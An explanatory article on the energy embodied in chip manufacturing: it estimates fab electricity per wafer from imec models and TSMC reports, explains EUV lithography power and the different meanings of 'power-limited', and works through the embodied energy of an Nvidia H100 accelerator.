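# Energy embodied in chip manufacturing, and whether the expansion of chip factories is limited by power

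## What is embodied energy, and what does it mean for a fab to be power-limited?

Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a product, from mining the raw materials to packing the finished item. For a computer chip, most of it is electricity, and much of that electricity is used in fabs, the factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Demand for artificial intelligence has set off a rush to build more fabs, because AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A fab needs power long before any accelerator does useful work, and the accelerators then need power of their own for years. A shortage of electricity is already delaying some of the data centres that house these chips. Whether it is also delaying fabs depends on how much energy it takes to make a chip, and on what "power-limited" means when applied to an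 industry.

### From quartz to server

Chipmaking begins with quartz. An electric furnace heats it with coal or charcoal to produce raw silicon, which is about 98.5 to 99% pure. That is pure enough for alloys but far too impure for electronics. Chemical plants react the silicon with chlorine to make a compound, distil it, and convert it back into a very pure solid called polysilicon. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, draw a single large crystal from the melt, slice it and polish the slices. Much of the silicon is wasted along the way. Williams, Ayres and Heller (2002), in *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip*, calculated that each kilogram of wafer took 9.4 kg of raw silicon and that the whole chain used about 2,130 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram of wafer, some 160 times the energy needed to make a kilogram of raw silicon. These figures are old, and those for some steps came from a single source.

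The wafer that arrives at a modern fab is usually 300 mm across. Machines build the chips on it in layers by repeating a cycle that Li (2023) describes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, altering the resist where the light lands. Developing washes away part of the resist, and gases or chemical baths etch the film underneath. For some layers, another machine fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. The wafer is then cleaned, and the cycle starts again. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers and takes hundreds of steps in all.

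Dust ruins chips, so fabs make them in air with no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre. A clean hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. Fans continuously move this air through filters, which takes a lot of energy. In a breakdown from around 2002 that Williams and colleagues took from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, ventilation and chilling together accounted for 46% of a fab's energy, and the machines that work on the wafers accounted for 35%.

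After the last layer, testers check which of the dies, the individual chips on the wafer, work. The working share is the yield. Saws cut the dies apart, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a base that connects them to outside circuits. An accelerator also needs stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the processor on a slab of silicon that wires them together. Those memory dies are also made on wafers, which takes additional energy. The package then goes onto a board, and the board into a server with ordinary processors, more memory and cooling hardware.

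### Kilowatt-hours, gigawatts and fuel

A chip's operating energy is the electricity it uses in service, including its share of the electricity used by the server and cooling and lost in the power supply. Its energy payback time is how long it must run before its operating energy equals its embodied energy. Operating and embodied energy are easy to compare incorrectly because they are often given in different units.

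A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, and a terawatt-hour is an amount of energy. Using one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) takes 8.76 terawatt-hours. Semenova (2025), in *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, collected the sustainability reports of 28 chipmakers and found that they used about 131 terawatt-hours of energy in 2023, an average of about 15 gigawatts. These companies hold 68% of the world's chipmaking capacity, so the industry as a whole uses more.

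Confusing electricity with primary energy is a harder mistake to avoid. Primary energy is energy at the point where people can first use it, such as the heat from burning coal, and a power station turns only part of that heat into electricity. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, American fossil-fuel plants burned 9,213 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel for each kilowatt-hour they generated in 2017, while a kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 Btu. Williams and colleagues used a world average of 10.7 megajoules (MJ) of fuel per kilowatt-hour, against 3.6 MJ in the electricity. Their estimate for fab electricity, 1.5 kWh per square centimetre of wafer, is therefore 5.4 MJ of electricity or 16 MJ of primary energy. Dividing embodied energy measured as primary energy by operating energy measured as electricity overstates manufacturing's energy use relative to operation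 by a factor of nearly three.

Wind and solar power make the problem worse because they burn no fuel, so statisticians have to choose a convention for counting their primary energy. Until 2023 the EIA counted the fuel a fossil plant would have burned to generate the same electricity. Now it counts only the electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *How Is Primary Energy Defined and Used?* (2024) puts American wind power in 2022 at 3,845 trillion Btu under the old method and 1,484 trillion under the new one. Under the new method, a fab that switched from fossil power to wind could report that its primary energy had fallen by more than half, even if it used just as much electricity as before. Electricity is therefore the safer unit for questions about grids, and primary energy is useful when the total has to include fuel burned to make gases, chemicals and metals.

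### Where the count stops

Every figure for embodied energy has a boundary that sets which activities it counts, and the choice of boundary can affect the figure more than the measurement does. *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing* (Rolin, 2022) describes two boundaries that the Belgian research centre imec uses. "Gate-to-gate" covers the machines, utilities and building operations inside the fab. "Cradle-to-gate" adds the supply of everything that comes in, which in imec's model of a fab means blank wafers, five bulk gases, about 70 special gases, 50 chemicals and 20 minerals. The energy used outside the fab is called upstream energy.

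Williams and colleagues' data are for memory chips from about 2000 and are too old to represent current chips, but they show how widening the boundary step by step changes the energy total. All electricity is converted to fuel at 10.7 MJ per kWh.

| What the count includes | Running total, MJ of primary energy per cm² of wafer |
|---|---|
| Fab electricity alone | 16 |
| Plus fuel burned at the fab | 17 |
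| Plus making the blank wafer | 21 |
| Plus making the chemicals (industrial grade) | 22 |
| Plus packaging | 26 |

The figure for chemicals is the least reliable, because fabs need extremely pure chemicals and Williams and colleagues could find energy data only for ordinary industrial grades. When they instead assumed that purifying these chemicals takes as much energy as purifying the silicon compound, their estimate of the fossil fuel needed to make one finished memory chip rose from 1.2 kg to 2.3 kg.

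A newer estimate is similar. In *Economic and Embodied Energy Analysis of Integrated Circuit Manufacturing Processes*, Nagapurkar and Das (2022) modelled five types of chip at roughly the 20 nm node (a node is a generation of manufacturing technology). They estimated that making the chips, before packaging, takes 9 to 38 MJ of primary energy per square centimetre. Electricity and gas used on site made up about 75% of that, and nitrogen another 13%. The older figures give an on-site share of 77%, also before packaging. This agreement between studies twenty years apart is somewhat reassuring, but both leave out the energy used to make the fab's machines, and Nagapurkar and Das counted only the 25 most expensive of some 235 materials. The upstream share is therefore probably higher than a quarter.

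The consultancy BCG estimates that manufacturing tools add another 20 to 30% to chipmakers' upstream emissions. If energy follows roughly the same proportions, the tools would raise total embodied energy by less than a tenth. BCG leaves out the buildings because they last up to 50 years.

The figure for embodied energy also depends on the unit it is divided by. A fab manager wants energy per wafer, or per wafer and mask layer (one patterned layer of the chip). A buyer wants energy per working die, which includes the energy used to make dies that failed. In the example Williams and colleagues used, only 75% of the silicon entering the fab left it as working memory.

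The answer changes again when the boundary expands from the chip to the server. The available figures here are for emissions, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a section of the French supercomputer Jean Zay with 1,456 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each GPU accounts for 164 kg, an eighth of the 1,312 kg that NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives for a board of eight. Every four GPUs share a host computer that adds 1,400 kg, bringing the total per GPU to 514 kg. Storage, power equipment and cooling raise it to about 1,490 kg, nine times the figure for the GPU alone. Part of that last increase overstates the GPUs' share, because the cooling system should last 20 years and the power equipment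 25, compared with ten for the computers.

Google's figures are more evenly split. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 1,101 kg of emissions to each Google v5p accelerator: 585 kg for the accelerator itself, 299 kg for its share of the host and 218 kg for its share of the data centre building.

### Carbon as a stand-in for energy

It would be convenient to have those last figures in kilowatt-hours. Mostly they don't exist. NVIDIA's 2025 footprint summary for its B200 board, the successor to the H100 board, gives 2,274 kg CO2e and no energy total. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, who remark that there was almost no good data on making accelerators until the last two years, model carbon and the depletion of metals. Companies report this way because the accounting standards they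 follow are about emissions. Carbon does contain the energy figure, but buried among other things, as a formula in *Carbon-Efficient 3D DNN Acceleration* (2025) makes plain:

$$\text{carbon per cm}^2 = \frac{CI_{fab} \times EPA + C_{gas} + C_{material}}{Y}$$

*EPA*, the energy the fab uses per square centimetre, is the term that matters for power. *CI* is the carbon released per unit of that energy, *C*gas the greenhouse gases that escape from the process, *C*material the emissions from supplying raw materials, and *Y* the yield. Calculating the energy from a carbon figure requires all the other values, which manufacturers keep confidential. Google, for instance, does not disclose the die sizes of its newer accelerators.

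Fluorinated gases such as nitrogen trifluoride and sulphur hexafluoride, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, make up a large part of a fab's carbon footprint. The 28 companies in Semenova's sample emitted 18.9 million tonnes of CO2e directly in 2023 and another 38.9 million through the energy they bought. Fluorinated gases and wet chemicals account for 80 to 90% of a fab's direct emissions, so more than a quarter of the combined total did not come from energy use. A fab can destroy the fluorinated gases before they escape, which lowers its carbon footprint without saving electricity.

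The emissions from making a chip also depend on the grid. Nagapurkar and Das put emissions at 0.45 kg per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 0.67 kg in China, so the electricity used to make the same chip emits about 50% more in China. Companies may report "location-based" emissions, which follow the local grid, or "market-based" emissions, which give credit for clean power they have paid for. Google's 2023 average was 366 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 135 by the market-based one. Manufacturing and construction make up about 9% of a v5p accelerator's lifetime emissions by the location-based method and about 20% by the market-based one, though the electricity used is the same. Across Semenova's sample, energy use rose 125% between 2015 and 2023 while market-based emissions from it rose 71%, so the emissions figures understate the growth in energy use.

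Carbon figures are a poor guide to how many kilowatt-hours a fab will need from its utility, but they are still a fair guide to which part of a product took the most energy to make, at least where the parts come from similar grids. For example, *More than Carbon* (2025), a study of Nvidia's A100, attributes 81% of the card's manufacturing emissions and 80% of its fossil resource use to the GPU chip.

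### Three ways to be power-limited

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called AI a power-limited industry. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* interprets this as a timing problem, in which companies can build computing capacity much faster than utilities and regulators can build power systems. People also use "power-limited" to mean that there is too little energy or that power costs too much. A fab could face any one of these three problems without the others.

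A total-energy limit means that a country, or the world, cannot generate enough electricity for the fabs and everyone else. Fabs would take a large and rising share of all generation, and the reserve margin (generating capacity beyond expected peak demand) would shrink across the whole grid. Other users would face power cuts too, and a chipmaker would gain nothing by moving to another town on the same grid. For comparison with data centres, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI computing at tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026 and at only a few percent of American electricity use, well below air conditioning at 12%. AI's electricity use is growing fast from a modest base, which doesn't look like a country running out of energy.

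A delivery limit means that the energy exists but cannot reach a particular site by a particular date. Annual energy totals don't show whether this is happening. Evidence of a delivery limit would be a finished building with its machines in place but no grid connection, a utility offering a later year than the builder asked for, or a company choosing its second-best site because the best one had no spare power capacity. If the cleanroom or the lithography machines would have been late anyway, power was not the limit, whatever the company told the press. The evidence for a delivery limit is strong for data centres. Ostrovsky reports that grid connection points have been the bottleneck, and that AI companies have turned to gas turbines on their own land to get round it.

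A price limit means that a chipmaker could get the power on time but turns it down because the chips would not repay the cost. The relevant evidence is electricity's share of the cost of a wafer, and any production cuts or cancelled plans after electricity tariffs rise. Complaints about tariffs are weak evidence if the company keeps building. Data-centre operators seem far from this limit, since energy costs them little compared with hardware. Ostrovsky reasons that those who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

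Companies can exchange one of these limits for another by spending money. xAI avoided a delay by paying for its own turbines, and brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Where a government holds electricity tariffs down, a shortage causes queues rather than higher prices. Whether the limit is energy or its delivery also depends on the time of day. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption by partly shutting down at times of peak demand. A fab has much less scope to do this, because its cleanroom air must keep moving and its wafers spend months in production.

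## How much electricity does a wafer take, and why does each generation take more?

A 300 mm wafer of the most advanced chips takes roughly 2,000 to 3,000 kWh of electricity inside the fab, about as much as an average American home uses in three months. The lower figure comes from a model of a busy, well-run fab, and the higher one from the actual electricity use of the largest maker of advanced chips, some of whose fabs are still starting up. Newer generations take more electricity mainly because they need more manufacturing steps.

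### Machines and building

Several of a fab's electrical loads have little to do with any particular wafer, including the cleanroom air handling that stops it from powering down at peak hours. In a November 2025 presentation, *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing*, Gallagher uses imec's model of a typical high-volume fab to divide its electricity among process equipment, infrastructure and utilities. Between 40 and 50% goes to something other than processing wafers. Nagapurkar and Das assumed a similar split for chips at about 20 nm, with 15 kWh per mask layer for the machines that work on the wafer and 12.27 kWh, or 45%, for everything else. In the breakdown from around 2002, the machines used 35% of the electricity. Their share seems to have grown, though part of the difference may come from which category each source puts the pumps in.

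Pumps are hard to categorize because they stand in the subfab, the floor below the cleanroom, but serve individual machines. Most etching and deposition happens in vacuum chambers, and the pumps have to hold the vacuum whether or not there is a wafer inside. The gases they draw out are often toxic or strong greenhouse gases, so scrubbers destroy them, in many cases with electric heat. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, runs its electric scrubbers at 700 to 1,000°C. It used to keep the backup scrubbers just as hot in case a main unit failed. In 2025 it finished introducing a sleep mode for 2,444 backup units, which saved 85 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kWh). Over a year, that is about 4 kW of continuous power per unit.

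Nearly all the electricity a machine uses becomes heat, and chillers use additional electricity to remove that heat from the building. Other equipment purifies water for rinsing wafers, and compresses and dries air. Cleanrooms need yellow light where wafers have photoresist on them, because bluer light would expose the photoresist. TSMC saved 60 GWh in 2025 by replacing its yellow lamps with LEDs. Replacing pumps and chillers saved it 42 GWh.

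Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin, in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, found that lithography scanners use more electricity than any other group of machines at the 3 nm node. For a 2 nm wafer, imec (2025) attributes nearly 40% of all emissions to lithography and dry etching together, although some of the etching share comes from escaping gas rather than electricity.

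### Why smaller features need more steps

Until recently, the best lithography machines in fabs used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. This wavelength is too long to print lines as close together as a modern chip needs, so fabs found ways to build a dense pattern out of several sparse ones. In quadruple patterning, for example, the fab prints a set of lines and coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two walls of film for each line. Doing this twice turns one line into four, but every round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, each with its own machine, pumps and scrubber.

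In 2020 imec estimated how much electricity this extra work takes by listing the process steps for each node from 28 nm to 2 nm, multiplying each machine's average power by the time it spends on a wafer, and adding up the results. Electricity per wafer rose by a factor of 3.46 from 28 nm to 2 nm, more than ultrapure water (2.3) or greenhouse gas emissions (2.5). It rose in every part of the process, from making the transistors to wiring them together and making the contacts between transistors and wiring. Besides needing extra patterning, newer chips have more levels of wiring and more elaborate structures for packing transistors closely.

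The power data came from imec's fab and from equipment suppliers, but the model's figures for the newest nodes were forecasts. Chips at 5 nm had entered volume production only that year, and 3 nm and 2 nm chips had not yet done so. imec assumed that 2 nm fabs would use a new transistor made of stacked sheets of silicon and would bury some power lines beneath the transistors. A fab that made other choices would use a different amount of electricity. The figures also cover only the process steps, so electricity use for a whole fab, including the building, may not have risen by the same factor.

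A newer wafer holds many more transistors than an older one, so the energy per transistor has fallen even as the energy per wafer has risen. In imec's model, that decline levels off at 3 nm and 2 nm.

Memory chips show a similar rise. Nagapurkar and Das estimated that the energy needed to make DRAM, a common type, more than doubled between the 110 nm and 14 nm nodes. They assumed that every mask layer took the same energy at every node, so their estimate mostly reflects the doubling in the number of layers. If individual layers also took more energy at newer nodes, the true increase was larger.

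### The megawatt machine

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography removes some of the repetition. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines in one exposure, but making that light takes a great deal of power. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to keep it in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs around 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors.

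ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the energy use of a recent model, the NXE:3800E, as 5.5 kWh per wafer pass (one exposure of one wafer) in 2025. The figure was 5.9 kWh in 2024, and ASML had aimed for 5.1. Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* puts current speeds at about 220 wafers an hour. At 5.5 kWh per pass, one machine would draw about 1.2 megawatts. Even the 1,000 watts of EUV light from ASML's newest source would be less than a thousandth of that power.

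An EUV machine draws about ten times as much power as a 193 nm machine, according to imec. But EUV can use less electricity per wafer, because one EUV exposure replaces a long chain of other steps. In 2020, imec calculated that for the finest wiring, an EUV machine has to process 110 wafers an hour to match the electricity use per wafer of quadruple patterning. Current machines are twice as fast, though they may also draw more power than the ones imec modelled. Later, imec compared a complete 7 nm process with and without EUV. The EUV version took significantly less energy per wafer, but imec did not publish a percentage.

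EUV scanners also account for a smaller share of the total than their power draw suggests. If a wafer passed through the NXE:3800E 20 times, for example, it would use 110 kWh there, about a twentieth of the electricity it needs overall. Lithography can still be the largest single user, because hundreds of other steps share the rest and imec's model also attributes to the scanners the electricity used by the utilities that serve them.

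EUV slows the growth in energy per wafer but doesn't stop it. imec expects fabs to need several EUV exposures for patterns that repeat at intervals of less than 30 nm, so they would again have to repeat steps, this time on a machine that uses much more power. A more sensitive resist helps because it needs less light and lets the machine work faster. imec reports cutting the dose of light by 18% for a pattern that repeats every 28 nm, with the printed lines about as smooth as before.

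### From carbon back to kilowatt-hours

imec has mostly published its recent results as carbon, but some of them contain enough information to recover the electricity. Gallagher and colleagues put the footprint of a 3 nm wafer at 1,420 kg CO2e in a fab that treats its exhaust gases. Electricity accounts for 72% of this, at an industry average of 0.509 kg per kWh:

$$\frac{1{,}420 \times 0.72}{0.509} \approx 2{,}000 \text{ kWh per wafer}$$

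Dividing the wafer's electricity use by its area of 707 cm² gives 2.8 kWh per square centimetre. We can check this against the same presentation's figures for the French grid, which emits only 0.052 kg per kWh. Moving the model fab there reduces the footprint by 898 kg, to 522 kg. If cleaner electricity explains the whole drop, the wafer takes 1,965 kWh.

For a 2 nm wafer, imec's 2025 figures put emissions at about 1,600 kg, with up to 60% from electricity. At the same industry-average carbon intensity, that is at most 1,900 kWh, or 2.7 kWh per square centimetre. This is slightly below the 3 nm estimate, probably because of rounding and changes to the model, since a 2 nm wafer should not need less electricity than a 3 nm one. Gallagher's November 2025 presentation uses a newer version of the model, and its chart of electricity per wafer goes no higher than 2,000 kWh, even for A14, a 1.4 nm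 node that is not yet in production.

These figures are for an imaginary fab that steadily makes large numbers of wafers, which real fabs don't manage every year. imec warns that the results depend on assumptions about volume and how fully the machines are used.

### TSMC's average, and what happened in 2023

TSMC reports how much electricity it uses per mask layer on a 300 mm wafer, averaged over the whole company. The figure was 25.9 kWh in 2021, 27.7 in 2022, 40.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2024 and 34.7 in 2025. The 46% jump from 2022 to 2023 is far too large to have come from a change in technology.

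Underused fabs are the most likely cause of the rise in electricity use per layer. TSMC had planned capacity for 16 to 17 million wafers in 2023 and expected to ship 14 to 15 million. Demand fell, and TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024) shows that the company shipped only 12.0 million, down from 15.3 million in 2022. Its electricity use still rose by 10%. Dividing each year's electricity use by the figure per layer implies that TSMC made about 25% fewer layers. Even if electricity use had stayed the same, that fall would have raised the average from 27.7 to about 37 kWh per layer. The growth in electricity use accounts for the rest of the increase.

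A shift towards more demanding chips could also have raised the average. Nodes at 7 nm and below grew from 53% to 58% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2023, when its 3 nm process was just starting up. TSMC's figures for the 5 nm process alone help separate the two explanations. In its third year of production, this process made 1.6 times as many layers per kWh as in its first. In 2023, its fourth year, output per kWh fell back to the first-year level, and in 2024 it returned to 1.6 times that level. The technology was the same throughout, so a change in the product mix can't explain the drop.

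TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* gives the same explanation for the company's older nodes, attributing the increase in their carbon footprints mainly to low use of capacity in 2023, along with a wider count of raw materials. In the *TSM Q4 2023 Earnings Call*, the company also cited low use of capacity as a main reason for that year's lower profit margin, together with the start of 3 nm production.

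Empty fabs therefore explain most of the jump, but they don't explain 2025 well. TSMC shipped about 15 million wafers that year, nearly as many as in 2022, but used 25% more electricity per layer. Part of the reason is probably the new fabs it was bringing into service in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. A new fab runs its air handling, chillers and pumps for months while engineers test the process, and it produces little to sell. TSMC blames these sites for its high water use per layer, and they took about 20% of its tap water in 2025. If they took a similar share of the electricity, the average without them would be about 28 kWh per layer, almost the same as in 2022. The growing share of EUV layers may also have contributed, but TSMC's figures don't separate the two effects.

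### A worked example

To get from layers to wafers, the average has to be multiplied by a number of mask layers. Dividing TSMC's electricity by its shipments gives about 1,920 kWh for an average wafer in 2025, which at 34.7 kWh per layer means about 55 layers. A 5 nm or 3 nm wafer has more than that, and the most complex chips have up to 100. With 80 layers as a reasonable assumption:

$$80 \times 34.7 = 2{,}776 \text{ kWh per wafer}, \qquad \frac{2{,}776}{707} \approx 3.9 \text{ kWh per cm}^2$$

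Adding or removing ten layers changes the total by about 350 kWh. The example's larger weakness is that it applies a company-wide average to one kind of wafer. An EUV layer may well take more electricity than a layer on an older-generation car chip, and if so, the true figure for an advanced wafer is higher.

TSMC's carbon figures offer a rough check. The highest footprint it gives for a wafer in 2025 is 2,109 kg. In its previous assessment, 84% of the footprint came from the fab and the rest from raw materials. Electricity accounts for 84% of the fabs' emissions. At the Taiwanese grid's 0.474 kg per kWh, this implies about 3,100 kWh for the wafer.

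That is 50% more than imec's 2,000 kWh, and most of the gap is probably due to what each number includes. TSMC's total covers its research centre, its packaging plants and the fabs that were starting up. At the 2022 rate of 27.7 kWh per layer, the same 80-layer wafer would take about 2,200 kWh, only 10% more than imec's model gives. The model is a fair guide to electricity use per wafer in a full fab running a mature process, but TSMC's average is a better guide to how much a growing chipmaker will draw from the grid per wafer.

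### The Oak Ridge estimate

Nagapurkar and Das at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated a range of 9 to 38 MJ per square centimetre. This looks several times larger than any of the figures above because it is in primary energy and includes materials. At roughly 10 MJ of primary energy per kilowatt-hour, the 75% used on site is equivalent to 0.7 to 2.9 kWh per square centimetre, or 500 to 2,000 kWh per wafer. This slightly overstates the electricity because the on-site share includes natural gas.

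The top of the range deserves more trust than the bottom. Nagapurkar and Das report an average standard deviation of 12 MJ, or 35% of the mean, so the mean is about 34 MJ. They also treat energy as proportional to the number of mask layers, and the layer counts of their five chips differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is too little to produce a fourfold range of energy.

Their figure of 27.27 kWh per layer, which includes both the machines and the building, is very close to what TSMC reported in 2022. The agreement is partly luck, because they based their assumption on a 2015 article from the machine maker Applied Materials and a 2016 study of flat-panel display factories.

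| Estimate | What it covers | kWh per wafer | kWh per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagapurkar and Das, about 20 nm | On-site energy, converted from primary energy | 500–2,000 | 0.7–2.9 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, 3 nm | Electricity of a model fab | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| imec, 2 nm | Electricity of a model fab | up to 1,900 | up to 2.7 |
| TSMC, 80 layers at the 2022 average | All company electricity | 2,200 | 3.1 |
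| TSMC, 80 layers at the 2025 average | All company electricity | 2,800 | 3.9 |

Around 2000, fabs making memory chips used about 1.5 kWh of electricity per square centimetre of wafer. Advanced wafers now take two to two and a half times as much per square centimetre.

### Energy used before the fab

None of the figures for imec or TSMC in the table includes upstream energy, which TSMC's emissions suggest may be large. The company attributed 39% of its 21.0 million tonnes of emissions in 2024 to its supply chain and other indirect sources, and 73% of 49.6 million tonnes in 2025. The share rose because TSMC began counting more of its indirect emissions to meet the rules of the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate plans. The largest item in the new count is capital goods, meaning machines and buildings.

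Capital goods account for about 22.4 million tonnes of emissions, purchased materials and services for 10.4 million, and the supply of fuel and energy for 2.7 million. TSMC's own electricity use caused 11.1 million. Per wafer shipped, purchased materials and services account for about 690 kg and electricity for 740 kg. Gallagher and colleagues attribute a much smaller share of their 3 nm wafer's footprint to materials and waste, 19% or 270 kg. TSMC's category is broader, since it includes packaging and testing by outside companies.

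If emissions are a rough guide to energy, making the materials for a wafer takes between a quarter as much energy as the fab's electricity (in imec's model) and nearly as much (in TSMC's accounts). The Oak Ridge estimate is about a third, but it leaves out many materials.

Under the usual accounting rules, a company counts all the emissions from making a machine in the year it buys the machine, even if it uses the machine for a decade or more. TSMC was building fabs on three continents in 2025, so much of its 22.4 million tonnes for capital goods belongs to wafers it has not made yet. But even if only half belonged to the wafers of 2025, machines and buildings would account for more emissions than materials do. BCG's estimate that tools add 20 to 30% to upstream emissions looks low beside this, though TSMC's figure also includes buildings.

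Suppliers use this energy at their own sites, so it adds to a chip's embodied energy but not to the size of the grid connection the fab needs.

### As a process gets older

Energy per wafer usually falls after a node has been in production for a while. More wafers pass through the same building, so each accounts for a smaller share of the energy used for air handling and chilling, and engineers find ways to shorten steps or turn equipment down. TSMC aims to double the number of mask layers each process completes per kWh within five years of volume production, which would halve the electricity used per layer.

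The 5 nm process missed the target. It reached 1.6 times its first-year efficiency in the fifth year and 1.8 times in the sixth, when electricity use per layer was 44% lower than in the first year. The 3 nm process is ahead of schedule, at 1.5 times in its second year against a goal of 1.2. Chao (2026), in *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway*, written for the Taiwan Climate Action Network, takes this as evidence that the five-year target is achievable. However, TSMC seems to have started the five-year count late, since it treats 2025 as the second year of 3 nm production but had earlier announced that the process entered volume production in 2022.

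The recovery from 2023 also makes recent progress look greater than it was. Between 2023 and 2025 the carbon footprint per wafer fell by 46.5% in TSMC's advanced fabs and by 8.8% in its older ones. Some of the improvement in the advanced fabs must come from filling them again and from the 3 nm process getting past its first months of production.

Deliberate savings come from many small measures. Gallagher estimates that a 28 nm fab making a million wafers a year would save 6 million kWh annually, or 6 kWh per wafer, if it used a faster cleaning method in a tenth of its wet steps. TSMC counted 2,141 measures in 2025, which saved about 900 GWh a year, or 3% of its electricity. Roughly half came from specifying more efficient parts in new machines.

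TSMC's efforts to save energy have included its EUV machines. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that the company had already cut their power use by 24% by methods it did not disclose. In September 2025 it began installing a system that lowers a machine's power when production doesn't need it. According to TSMC (2025), a machine draws 44% less power in this mode but is in it only part of the time, so the saving over a year is about 8%. TSMC expects the system to save 190 GWh in total by 2030, about a fifth of what all the measures it introduced in 2025 save in one year.

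Chao calculates that TSMC's energy savings in 2025 offset only about 28% of that year's increase in its electricity use.

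## How much energy is embodied in one AI accelerator?

Making the silicon for one Nvidia H100, the company's main accelerator in 2023 and 2024, takes about 200 kWh of fab electricity, and more than half of that goes into its memory. The newer B200, which has two processor dies, takes about 350 kWh. Adding materials, packaging, the circuit board and a share of the server brings the H100's total to between 650 and 1,250 kWh. The range is wide because most of the figures for those extra parts measure carbon emissions rather than energy.

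### The processor and its memory

The most detailed public calculation comes from Greenpeace East Asia, which campaigns for chipmakers to use renewable power. Alex de Vries, founder of Digiconomist and a doctoral researcher at VU Amsterdam, explains the method in *Appendix A. Methodology*.

An H100 has one processor die of 814 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, and 57 of them fit on a wafer. Greenpeace assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, so a die this big will often have at least one. A standard formula, the Murphy model, turns the die's area *A* and the defect density *D* into a yield:

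$$Y = \left(\frac{1-e^{-AD}}{AD}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1-e^{-0.814}}{0.814}\right)^2 \approx 0.47$$

Greenpeace uses 46.4%, or 26.4 good dies per wafer, and assumes that another 1% fail in packaging. For the wafer it takes 2.87 kWh per square centimetre from imec's 2020 model, or 2,030 kWh in all. The processor's share is then:

$$\frac{2{,}030}{57 \times 0.464 \times 0.99} \approx 78 \text{ kWh}$$

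Only about 30% of the wafer's area ends up in a working processor.

The H100's 80 gigabytes of memory sit in five stacks. Each stack has eight memory dies on top of a base die that connects them to the processor, which makes 45 dies in total. A wafer holds 476 of these much smaller dies, and Greenpeace assumes that 80% survive manufacture and stacking. It puts a memory wafer at 1,036 kWh, half as much as a processor wafer:

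$$\frac{1{,}036 \times 45}{476 \times 0.80 \times 0.99} \approx 124 \text{ kWh}$$

The processor and memory together embody 201 kWh. Memory accounts for most of this because its 45 dies have a combined area of 54 cm², compared with 8 cm² for the processor.

The yield assumed for the processor is probably too low. The defect density dates from 2020, when TSMC's 5 nm process was new, and the calculation treats every die with a defect as scrap. Designers of large chips usually include spare cores so that a chip with a faulty core can still be sold. If 80% of the dies were good enough to sell, the processor would take 45 kWh to make and the whole set of chips about 170 kWh. However, the energy assumed per wafer may also be too low, because imec's model describes a busy, well-run fab. At the 2,800 kWh per wafer that TSMC's 2025 average implies, the processor would take 107 kWh and the set about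 230 kWh.

The memory figure is less certain. Greenpeace had no electricity data for memory wafers, so it used imec's value for a 10 nm processor wafer because memory makers call their own processes "10 nm class". That value doesn't include the electricity used to make connections through the dies and stack them. The 80% yield was a target that the Korean memory maker SK hynix said it had nearly reached for a newer type of memory than the H100's. At a 60% yield, making the memory would take 165 kWh instead of 124.

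### Packaging, board and server

The processor and memory sit on a slab of silicon called an interposer, and TSMC's process for mounting them on it is called CoWoS. Interposers are also made from wafers, but Greenpeace leaves out the electricity needed to make them. They have no transistors, so their wafers need few mask layers. If we assume ten layers at TSMC's 2022 average of 27.7 kWh per layer, an interposer wafer takes about 280 kWh. Greenpeace assumes that one wafer serves nine H100s, which would add 31 kWh to each. Nine looks too low, because the dies on an H100's interposer cover only about 15 cm² and a 707 cm² wafer has room for perhaps 25 interposers of that size. At 25 per wafer, the interposer would add about 11 kWh to each H100.

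The best source for the board is NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*. The consultancy WSP calculated the emissions from making a board with eight H100s, and a third party reviewed the result. Suppliers provided data for parts that make up more than 92% of the board's weight, but most of the 24 kg board is metal and chips weigh very little, so high coverage by weight doesn't guarantee good coverage of the chips. WSP also used imec's model to estimate emissions from the fabs. Of the 164 kg of CO2e per accelerator, memory accounts for 68 kg, other chips for 42 kg, cooling parts for 29 kg and assembly for 14 kg.

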